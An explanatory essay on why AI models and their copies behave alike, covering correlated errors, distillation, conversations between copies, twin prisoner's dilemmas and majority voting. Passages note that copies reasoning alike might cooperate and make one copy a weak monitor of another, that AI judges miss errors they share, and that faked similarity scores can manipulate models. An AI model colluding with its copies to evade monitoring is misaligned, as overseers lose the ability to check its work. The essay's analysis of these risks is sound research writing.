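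Random guessing may be too low a baseline. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, people who get it wrong are likely to choose Sydney, even if they have never met. Good tests often include such tempting wrong answers. An error in the answer key would also raise agreement, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same mistake. As models improve, such questions could make up more of their remaining errors. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, though the study does not show how much.

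Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, for 1,800 pairs. They hand-labelled 450 of the pairs and subtracted the human rating from each model's rating. Between models from different companies, the resulting errors had an average correlation of about 0.65. But subtracting the same human rating from two models' ratings can itself create a correlation, which would be 0.5 if the person and both models made independent errors of the same size.

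Wenger and Kenett, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that on creative tasks, answers from different models resembled one another much more than answers from different people did. Together with the Artificial Hivemind results, this suggests that models are alike in more than their knowledge of the right answers.

### Do models represent the world in the same way?

Models might give similar answers because their internal representations are similar. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input such as a sentence or picture. Two models may use unrelated numbers, but both may place a dog closer to a wolf than to a teapot. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that representations are converging as models improve. It reports that vision and language models agreed more about the distances between inputs as the models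 grew, and suggests that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes part of this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. The first paper therefore corrects for the scores that would arise by chance, which it estimates by shuffling the inputs. After the correction, measures that compare all the distances between items showed little increase with model size, but measures of whether two models give an item the same nearest neighbours still showed a clear increase. So large models may increasingly agree that the wolf is one of the dog's closest neighbours, without agreeing on how close it is.

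The dispute is not settled. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and keep the highest similarity score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting this maximum for chance can itself remove the trend toward convergence, so broader convergence remains possible.

Some of the similarity between models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, where the maximum is 1. Training made the models less alike by this measure, and much of their similarity came from their shared design. The paper also reports that similarity was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, and that models with similar representations of a problem could still reason about it differently. Similar representations are therefore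 weak evidence that two models will give the same answer.

### Data, post-training and distillation

Models trained on much of the same public text learn similar facts and errors and have similar gaps. The Pythia results suggest that shared text has the strongest effect on common patterns, because models trained on the same text still disagreed about rare words. Shared text could also help explain why accurate models agree more, if they have all learned the common patterns well. But companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how much text two commercial models share.

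Post-training can make similar models more alike. In the earlier example, the typicality bias turned a 60–40 preference between two jokes into 88–12. Two base models that both start with the 60–40 preference become more likely to tell the same joke, but if they start with opposite preferences, the chance that they match falls from 48% to 21%. Narrowing each model's range of outputs makes separate models more alike only if they already share a preference or the new training pushes them toward the same one.

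Distillation, in which one model trains on another's output, is a more direct route to similarity. It can happen by accident, since text on the web increasingly comes from models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* notes that hidden traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a wide enough range of questions.

A student can learn more if it sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the tokens the teacher chose. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way, a liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Pairs that shared a trained model had no consistent advantage. The students' training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher still gave words for bears higher probabilities. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the effect.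 A common start matters less here because the probabilities directly reveal the teacher's preference.

Kim and colleagues' regression cannot separate these causes. Two models from one company may share data, post-training and a teacher, but the regression would count all three as "same developer". Text-unicorn and Palmyra agreed almost perfectly on wrong answers. That seems too high for shared public text alone, since even the Pythia versions differed after training on the same collection. One model might have learned from the other, or the two names might refer to closely related models, but the answers alone cannot show which.

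## What happens when copies meet, or know they are copies?

Ashby's copies receive the same input but do not affect one another. When two copies of a language model talk, each copy's output becomes the other's input. Ashby called this feedback. The two copies then form one larger machine, and his results about shared input are not enough to determine whether they become alike.

### Copies in a loop

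Interaction can leave copies in different states even when any shared input would bring them to the same state. It can also bring copies to the same state when no shared input could do so. Two small machines, each with states 0 and 1 and inputs 0 and 1, show both effects.

The copycat machine moves to whatever number it receives, so any shared input puts all its copies in the same state. The parity machine is the permutation automaton described earlier, which changes state when it receives a 1 and stays where it is when it receives a 0. Suppose that two copies of each machine start at 0 and 1, and that at every step each copy receives its partner's present state:

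| Step | Two copycats | Two parity machines |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The copycats swap places forever, while the parity machines agree after one step. If the copycats took turns instead of moving at the same time, the first to move would join its partner and they would stay together.

Ashby's theorem still applies to a set of such pairs, because each pair is a determinate machine with no outside input. Different pairs can end in the same state. For example, all four possible pairs of parity machines end with both copies at 0. Mathematicians call an end state or cycle an attractor if many starting states lead to it. AI researchers use the word more loosely, for a theme or style that conversations between models keep drifting towards.

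### When Claude talks to Claude

In 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 could talk to each other about anything. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some exchanged only emoji or blank messages.

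Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less informative. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

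The interest in consciousness seems to come from the weights and the situation rather than the interaction. In the examples Anthropic published, the opening message already raised the experience of being an AI, before any reply. The later stages did depend on a long exchange. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but had not reached the emoji or the silence.

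One possible explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it receives. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, from Astral Codex Ten, compares this with passing a picture repeatedly through an AI image generator, which tends to end in a caricature. If each message were 3% more effusive than the one before, the tone would be almost six times as effusive after 60 messages, while a 3% decrease each time would leave only about 16% of the original level. A tendency too slight to notice in one answer could therefore dominate a long conversation. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has shown that it is the cause.

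Conversations between copies of later Claude models went differently. For its system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none of those of models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Copies of Opus 4.6 ended 57% of their conversations by trading single emoji. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies remained coherent but kept repeating that they were unable to finish.

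*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports a different result for one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Sonnet 4.5 still reached spiritual bliss, as did models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ partly because the two teams defined bliss differently. Anthropic looked for strings of capitalized affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort the conversations into phases and counted both meditative language and extreme brevity as bliss. The two teams also used different prompts.

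Lopez-Sola and colleagues then gave six models a survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, with the finished conversation still in the context. The conversation had raised scores on all four scales, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

### The weights or the partner?

Researchers can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the interaction by holding one fixed and changing the other. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes conversations between copies of the same model, repeated for many models with the same five openings. Each leading model's conversations ended in a characteristic way. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures. When they were instructed not to, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 they had produced a branching system for making decisions.

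The author also tested the open model OLMo at several points in its training. At one stage of supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations got stuck alternating between two messages, repeated word for word. After later training, the conversations were more varied. With only five conversations per version, chance may explain some of the details, but only the weights differed between versions.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Some pairs were two copies of one model, and others were two different models. Copies of each model tended to finish in a region of embedding space characteristic of that model. Repeated runs finished in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend.

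Ko and Geiping's measure, however, overstates how distinct these regions are. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the average squared distance of one model's endings from their own centre. They count any score above 1 as a separation, but the formula practically always gives more than 1. Even two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2. Gemini Flash scored 4.08, but three of the other seven models scored only a little above 2 and four scored below it. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model ends up in its own region.

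When two different models debated, they moved towards each other, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little and strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Anthropic had found the same habit when Haiku talked with its own copies, and half of those conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. The habit is therefore part of Haiku's weights, and other models pick it up through interaction.

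### Conventions without a leader

A naming game shows most clearly what interaction can add. Players meet in pairs, and each tries to choose the same name as its partner, using its own past meetings to guess what the partner will choose. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), copies of language models played this game. Whole populations settled on one name, although they had no leader and no copy could see the whole group. Some names won more often than others even when individual copies had shown no preference at the start.

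A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone in a large group chooses A or B, sees the choices of three random members, and adopts the more common choice for the next round. If a share x of the group chose A this time, the share next time is

3x² − 2x³

The share choosing A starts at 55% and rises over seven rounds to 57%, 61%, 66%, 74%, 83%, 92% and 98%. The rule ensures that each group will agree, but if a group starts evenly split, chance decides which choice gets the lead, so two groups of identical copies may adopt opposite conventions. A slight preference in the weights would lead most groups to the same choice.

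Ashery and colleagues also added committed copies that always chose a different name, and found that a minority of them could overturn an established convention. The simple game has an exact tipping point. Suppose the group has settled on A, and a fraction c of it now always chooses B. If y is the share of the other members who choose A, then A's share of the whole group is x = (1 − c)y. A can survive only if y = 3x² − 2x³ for some y above zero, which requires c to be at most 1/9. With 10% committed to B, about 93% of the others keep choosing A, but with 12%, all of them eventually switch.

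The tipping point depends on how the players use their memories, so 1/9 is not a prediction for people or language models. Ashery and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which people switched once the committed minority reached about 25%. Estimates from outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some changes in language to 40% for women's place in corporate leadership.

Agreement on a name is behavioural convergence. Each copy still remembers different meetings, so the copies remain in different states.

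### Moltbook

The agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026, start out much less alike. They have different owners, instructions and histories, and may run on different models. They post, reply to one another and vote on posts.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the average content of posts soon stabilized, while individual agents remained diverse and kept changing their vocabulary. The average can be stable even when agents differ, since a group split evenly between two extremes can have the same average as a group of moderates. No agent had lasting influence, and the network did not reach a consensus. The study attributes the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory.

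*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more convergence. Agents adopted the norms of the communities where they posted and objected when others broke them. After one of its posts received many votes, an agent posted more often, and its later posts moved further from its declared persona. These findings are compatible with the first study, because agents can follow the same local customs while writing about different things, and customs can differ between communities.

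Neither finding shows how much of the likeness came from interaction. That would require a comparison with similar agents that could not read one another's posts. Agents might drift away from their personas anyway as their contexts filled with other text, and agents that use the same model might write alike from the start. Conversations about consciousness, for example, are among the most popular on Moltbook. The Alignment Forum post describes a small imitation of the site, built with Moltbook's own prompts, in which the Claude agents were discussing consciousness after turn 20. The topic could therefore become common because many agents tend to raise it, even if it does not spread from one agent to the next.

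### A dilemma between twins

Copies can also affect one another's decisions without exchanging a word, if each knows that the other is a copy. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. You and another player each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Your payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

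You get more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The same is true for the other player, but if you both defect, you each get 1 instead of the 3 you would each get if you both cooperated.

In the twin version, the other player is a copy of you. Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who reason the same way will reach the same conclusion, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. A player who sees this should cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality.

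The copy need not be perfect. Suppose it makes the same choice as you with probability p, whichever choice you make. Your expected payoffs, given each choice, are then

cooperate: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

defect: 1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. At p = 0.9, the payoffs are 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating here, because it evaluates an action by what you should expect if you take it.

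Under causal decision theory, by contrast, you judge an action only by what it causes. Your choice does not cause the other copy's choice, so the probability q that the other copy cooperates is the same whatever you do. Cooperating is therefore worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, even if the copy is perfect.

The two sides disagree about whether q should stay fixed when you compare your options. An evidential theorist can point out that twins who both cooperate get 3 each, while twins who both defect get 1. A causal theorist can answer that the cooperators were lucky to have partners who cooperated, and that each would have done even better by defecting. Functional decision theory, a newer approach, treats the decision as the output of a procedure that both copies run. A different output would change what both copies do, so exact twins should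 cooperate. This argument is strongest for copies that run the same determinate calculation on the same input, because then one cannot cooperate while the other defects.

In this calculation, p is the chance that the other copy will match whichever choice you make, which can differ from how often the copies agree overall. Suppose each copy cooperates 5% of the time, independently of the other. They agree 90.5% of the time, well above 5/7, but mostly because both usually defect. If you cooperate, the other copy still has only a 5% chance of cooperating, so your expected payoff is 0.15, compared with 1.2 for defecting.

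Now suppose you do not know what your model is like, and think it equally likely that its copies cooperate 95% of the time or 5% of the time. The overall rate of agreement is again 90.5%, but this time your own choice is evidence about the model. If you cooperate, there is a 90.5% chance that the other copy does too, so p really is 0.905. To apply the rule, you therefore need to know how one copy's choice changes the odds on the other's, not just how often two copies have agreed.

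### Telling models that they face a copy

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten decisions at each score. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

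Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often because it treated the other player's choice as beyond its control, as a causal decision theorist would. GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten decisions at 80% but always defected at higher scores.

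The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. Their written reasoning often included the superrational argument when the score was high, and seldom mentioned the total welfare of both players. Many read the score as the chance that the other player would copy their choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Under that assumption, with the payoffs above, defecting always earns 1 and cooperating earns 3p on average, so cooperating is the better choice once p exceeds 1/3, instead of 5/7. The right threshold depends on what the other player does when it is not acting like you, which can't be determined from a similarity score alone.

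Which test the scores came from made little difference to the models' behavior, and Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable. A player that could fake a high score might therefore persuade such a model to cooperate, then defect and get the payoff of 5.

Cooperation was much harder with more than two players. If each of nine others independently has a 90% chance of acting as you do, there is only a 39% chance that they all will. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a game for larger groups, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund in each of several rounds. Telling models that they were playing against themselves, rather than another AI, changed how much they contributed.

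More capable models may be more open to the evidential argument. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a test with questions on which evidential and causal decision theory disagree. Models tended to favour the evidential answer more when they understood the theories better or had more computation to reason with. But Mythos 5 may have been following functional decision theory instead. It always gave the shared answer in the 90 cases where it concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it chose the functional answer in ten of the 12 cases where it concluded that they disagreed.

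These were answers to written problems, and a model may act differently when it has something to gain. Anthropic also cites an argument that reinforcement learning, which rewards actions for the results they cause, could push models towards causal reasoning instead. If copies do cooperate in this way, they could work together more easily, but relying on one copy to monitor another could also be harder.

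### Choosing the same thing without talking

In a pure coordination game, the players only need to make matching choices, and nobody gains by betraying a partner. People often do this by choosing a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot talk might both go to the Eiffel Tower.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared people with 16 language models on questions such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match the answer of a partner of the same kind, and some had to avoid matching it.

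| Goal | Two copies of one model agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give different answers | 27% | 4% |

When there was no reason to match or differ, every model agreed with its own copy substantially more often than people agreed with one another. Both people and models agreed more often when the goal was to match and less often when it was to differ. The models' natural likeness made matching easier and differing harder. Pairs of different models, and copies with different personas, agreed less often than identical copies in all three conditions.

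Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed what they wrote about the partner, but had little effect on how often they agreed. In a matching game, the obvious answer is a good choice with almost any partner, and copies tend to find the same answer obvious whether or not they know they are copies. The prisoner's dilemma is different because being like your partner is a reason to change your choice.

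Likeness can also help when the players want different things. In one game from *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two players do well only if they choose the same option. If both choose A, one gets 3 and the other 2. The standard solution for players who cannot tell which option the other will pick is to choose at random, with odds that leave the other player indifferent between the options. This gives each player an average of only 1.2. Two agents that independently chose A got 3 and 2, so even the agent that got 2 did better than it would have by randomizing. The study rotated the labels to check whether the models were just favouring a position in the list. For players who only want to match, such a bias would work well if both had it.

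*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compares more than 20 models with people, points out that agents built on different models may need focal points too. These agents can have different prompts or see different parts of a task and still have to choose the same action.

Making different choices is harder for copies, for a mathematical reason. As with single tokens, the chance that two independent copies match is the sum of the squares of the answers' probabilities. With n possible answers, this chance is at least 1/n (about 4% for the letters of the alphabet) and at most the probability of the most common answer. The 27% agreement in the table therefore means that, on average, the most common answer came up at least 27% of the time, even though the models were trying to avoid obvious answers. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure,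 but copies that reason alike may pick the same obscure answer.

Ballestero and colleagues found that a higher temperature reduced this problem but also made copies worse at matching. Having the models list many valid answers and then choose one at random helped. But if ten copies each choose one of ten places independently at random, they will cover only about 6.5 of them on average, by the same calculation as Ashby's hunters and deer. Exact copies that start in the same state and share a random seed would all go to one place, however well they reasoned. The copies must differ in some way to cover all ten places, and giving each one a different number from 1 to 10 would be enough.

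## How much is a group of copies worth compared with one?

Ten exact copies that start in the same state and share a random seed give the same answer, so asking all ten is no better than asking one. Copies that make their own random choices may disagree, and a vote can combine their answers. The value of the vote depends on how often the copies are wrong about the same questions.

### Counting correlated votes

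Suppose n copies answer a question, and each is right with probability p. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, each score has variance p(1 − p). If the scores are also independent, their average has variance p(1 − p)/n, so adding copies makes the average steadier.

Now suppose that any two scores have a correlation of r. To get the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different copies, each of which is rp(1 − p), and divide by n². The result is

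p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the theory of surveys. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies it to votes among several lines of reasoning.

| Correlation r | 3 copies | 10 copies | 100 copies | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
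| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.3, a hundred copies are worth about 3.3 votes, and a million are worth hardly any more.

Copies don't have to influence one another to be correlated. If they have the same context and draw their own random numbers, their answers to any one question are independent. But some questions are hard for all of them. If a copy is right with probability q on a particular question, and q varies around an average of p, then across the whole set of questions

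r = (variance of q) / (p(1 − p))

Even models from different companies can make highly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The nine votes were worth about two independent ones, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on the same stocks and dates. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three votes were worth 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if the errors had been independent. The 64.9% figure implies that each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so voting added almost nothing.

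*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' votes on whether software involves cryptography were worth about 1.6 independent votes. This figure is harder to interpret because it uses the correlation between the models' answers, not between their errors. Five perfect models would always agree, so this method would count them as one vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula applies directly only if the voters' errors have equal variances, as they do when all the voters are equally accurate.

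### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that an odd number of voters choose between two options, that each is right with the same probability p, and that they vote independently. If p is above ½, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below ½, that chance approaches 0. For three voters, the majority is right with probability

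3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.6, this is about 65%. For 101 voters, the figure is about 98%.

To see why a large group does so well, note that the majority is wrong only if the fraction of right votes is below ½, which is at least p − ½ away from its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of the fraction divided by (p − ½)². For independent votes, that limit is

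p(1 − p) / (n(p − ½)²)

and it shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof uses independence only to work out the variance. If the votes have a correlation of r, the variance never falls below rp(1 − p), so the proof no longer shows that a large group will be right.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the error that remains in one model of correlated voters, however many voters are added. Each voter has a hidden score for each question, partly shared with the other voters and partly its own, and is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula implies that even an unlimited group would be wrong about 12% of the time.

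### When a vote makes things worse

In that example the vote still helps, since one voter alone would be wrong 20% of the time. But a vote can also do harm. Suppose that a copy is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of a set of two-option questions. The other 40% contain some trap, and there it is right with probability only 0.3. One copy then scores

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

On any single question, copies that sample independently meet Condorcet's conditions. The majority vote of a large group is therefore almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the traps, so it scores 60%.

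| Copies | Majority is right | At least one copy is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% |
| 5 | 66% | 93% |
| 11 | 63% | 99% |
| 101 | 60% | Almost 100% |

The correlation between copies is about 0.385 here, so a large group counts as 2.6 votes, but its majority is right less often than one copy. The effective number of votes measures how steady the average is, not how often the majority is right. Two groups with the same p and r can differ greatly in how many questions most of their copies get wrong. As *Unanimously Bullish* points out, pairwise correlations do not determine the accuracy of even a three-way vote, which also depends on how often all three voters are right together.

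Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. If 30% of the copies answered a trap question correctly and the rest divided evenly among seven wrong answers, each wrong answer would get 10% of the votes and the right answer would win. The vote fails when most copies choose the same wrong answer.

Researchers have used this kind of vote with language models since 2022, under the name self-consistency. They sample several answers from one model and keep the most common. This corrects occasional errors, but with enough samples it can only return the model's most probable answer. It helps little if post-training has already made the copies almost certain to give that answer, right or wrong.

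Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the gain from a similar vote. Twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote programs for 224 contest problems. The researchers kept only programs that passed three basic tests. They let groups of these programs vote on each further test and counted a group as correct only if its majority vote passed all of them. Groups of five programs by the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

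### Search needs a checker

If a checker can reliably recognize a right answer, only one copy has to find it. Disagreement among the copies, which makes a vote unreliable, then helps by giving the checker more answers to choose from. In the example with traps, the chance that at least one of ten copies is right is about 99% overall and 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, on the trap questions alone.

The gain depends on the checker, though. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random from the answers it accepts. On a question where each copy is right with probability q, the chosen answer is right with probability

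q / (q + (1 − q)f)

With many candidate answers, the overall score is nearly 100% if f is very small, 92% if f is 0.1, and 75% if f is 0.5. If f is 1, the checker accepts everything and the score is back to 66%.

A checker that is a copy of the model may make the same mistakes as the model. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong answers to ordinary questions but all the wrong answers to the trap questions, the score is about 71%. That is a little better than one copy's score, but far below the 92% that someone might expect after testing the checker on ordinary questions.

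### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. Goel and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how alike each judge and each of the 39 judged models were. Their measure is

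(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would show if their errors were independent and fell evenly on the wrong options. In the earlier example of two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, the expected agreement is about 65%. The pair that failed on exactly the same questions agreed 92% of the time, so it would score 0.77. A pair that agreed only 66% of the time would score about 0.02.

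All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more like them. Part of this is deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble one another. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was right on 51% of the multiple-choice questions and the small Qwen on 41%.

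These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues say they have not established the cause. Shared style might contribute, but a judge can also rate similar models higher without any preference for them. For instance, a judge might work out its own answer and accept whatever matches it. In the example above, it would accept 92% of the answers from a model that fails on the same questions, and about 65% from an equally accurate model whose errors are independent.

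Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. As with the correlated errors described earlier, the baseline assumes that no wrong option attracts more errors than the others, so some of this similarity may come from the questions. But a judge that would choose the same wrong option will miss the error, whatever the cause. People may also rely on AI judges most to check the strongest models' work, because those errors are the hardest for people to find.

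### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers were taking majority votes among computer programs decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a thousand runs and fail independently, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a million.

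In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

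Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students' programs checked for only one of the two. Programs from different universities often failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher does not fully explain the joint failures.

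Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected. They argued that Knight and Leveson's programmers had worked too casually, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment at UCLA, six versions had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults instead of joint failures, although two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, co-run by one of their critics, John Kelly, that had again rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

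Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has also failed. How much that matters depends on the use. Their first paper described a Swedish railway where two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. If both programs failed with different outputs, the trains would stop safely, but an aircraft in flight may have no safe way to stop.

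Correlated failures make a vote less valuable, but it may still be well worth having. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the 1986 data that a single program failed about 698 times per million tests on average, while a vote among three failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold if failures had been independent. Littlewood and colleagues also found the gain hard to predict. In the NASA data, it ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold under six sets of conditions, and it tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable.

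### The same test with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models and five agent systems, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which give a model tools for programming. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests.

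Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the joint failures came from the same mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems made this mistake.

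Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single one to 131 for a majority vote, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents.

The averages make the improvement look more general than it was. One program accounted for 10,469 failures, over half the total. The other 47 averaged about 173, so 131 is only a modest improvement. In a group of three, two programs can easily outvote one very bad one. But if two share the circle mistake, they outvote the third even if it is right. The worst groups failed on 419 tests, nearly as many as the 429 on which any two programs failed together.

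### Different models or the best one?

Using different models can make errors less correlated, but it may also mean using worse models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system in which several models answer a question, and other models read the answers and write improved ones. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

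Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the variety of models was responsible. They had one model combine six answers, which came either from six different models or from the best of the six, WizardLM-2, sampled six times. The mixture scored 59.1% and the repeated model 65.7%. Alone, WizardLM-2 scored 53.1% and the weakest of the six scored 25.4%, so the mixture included some much worse answers.

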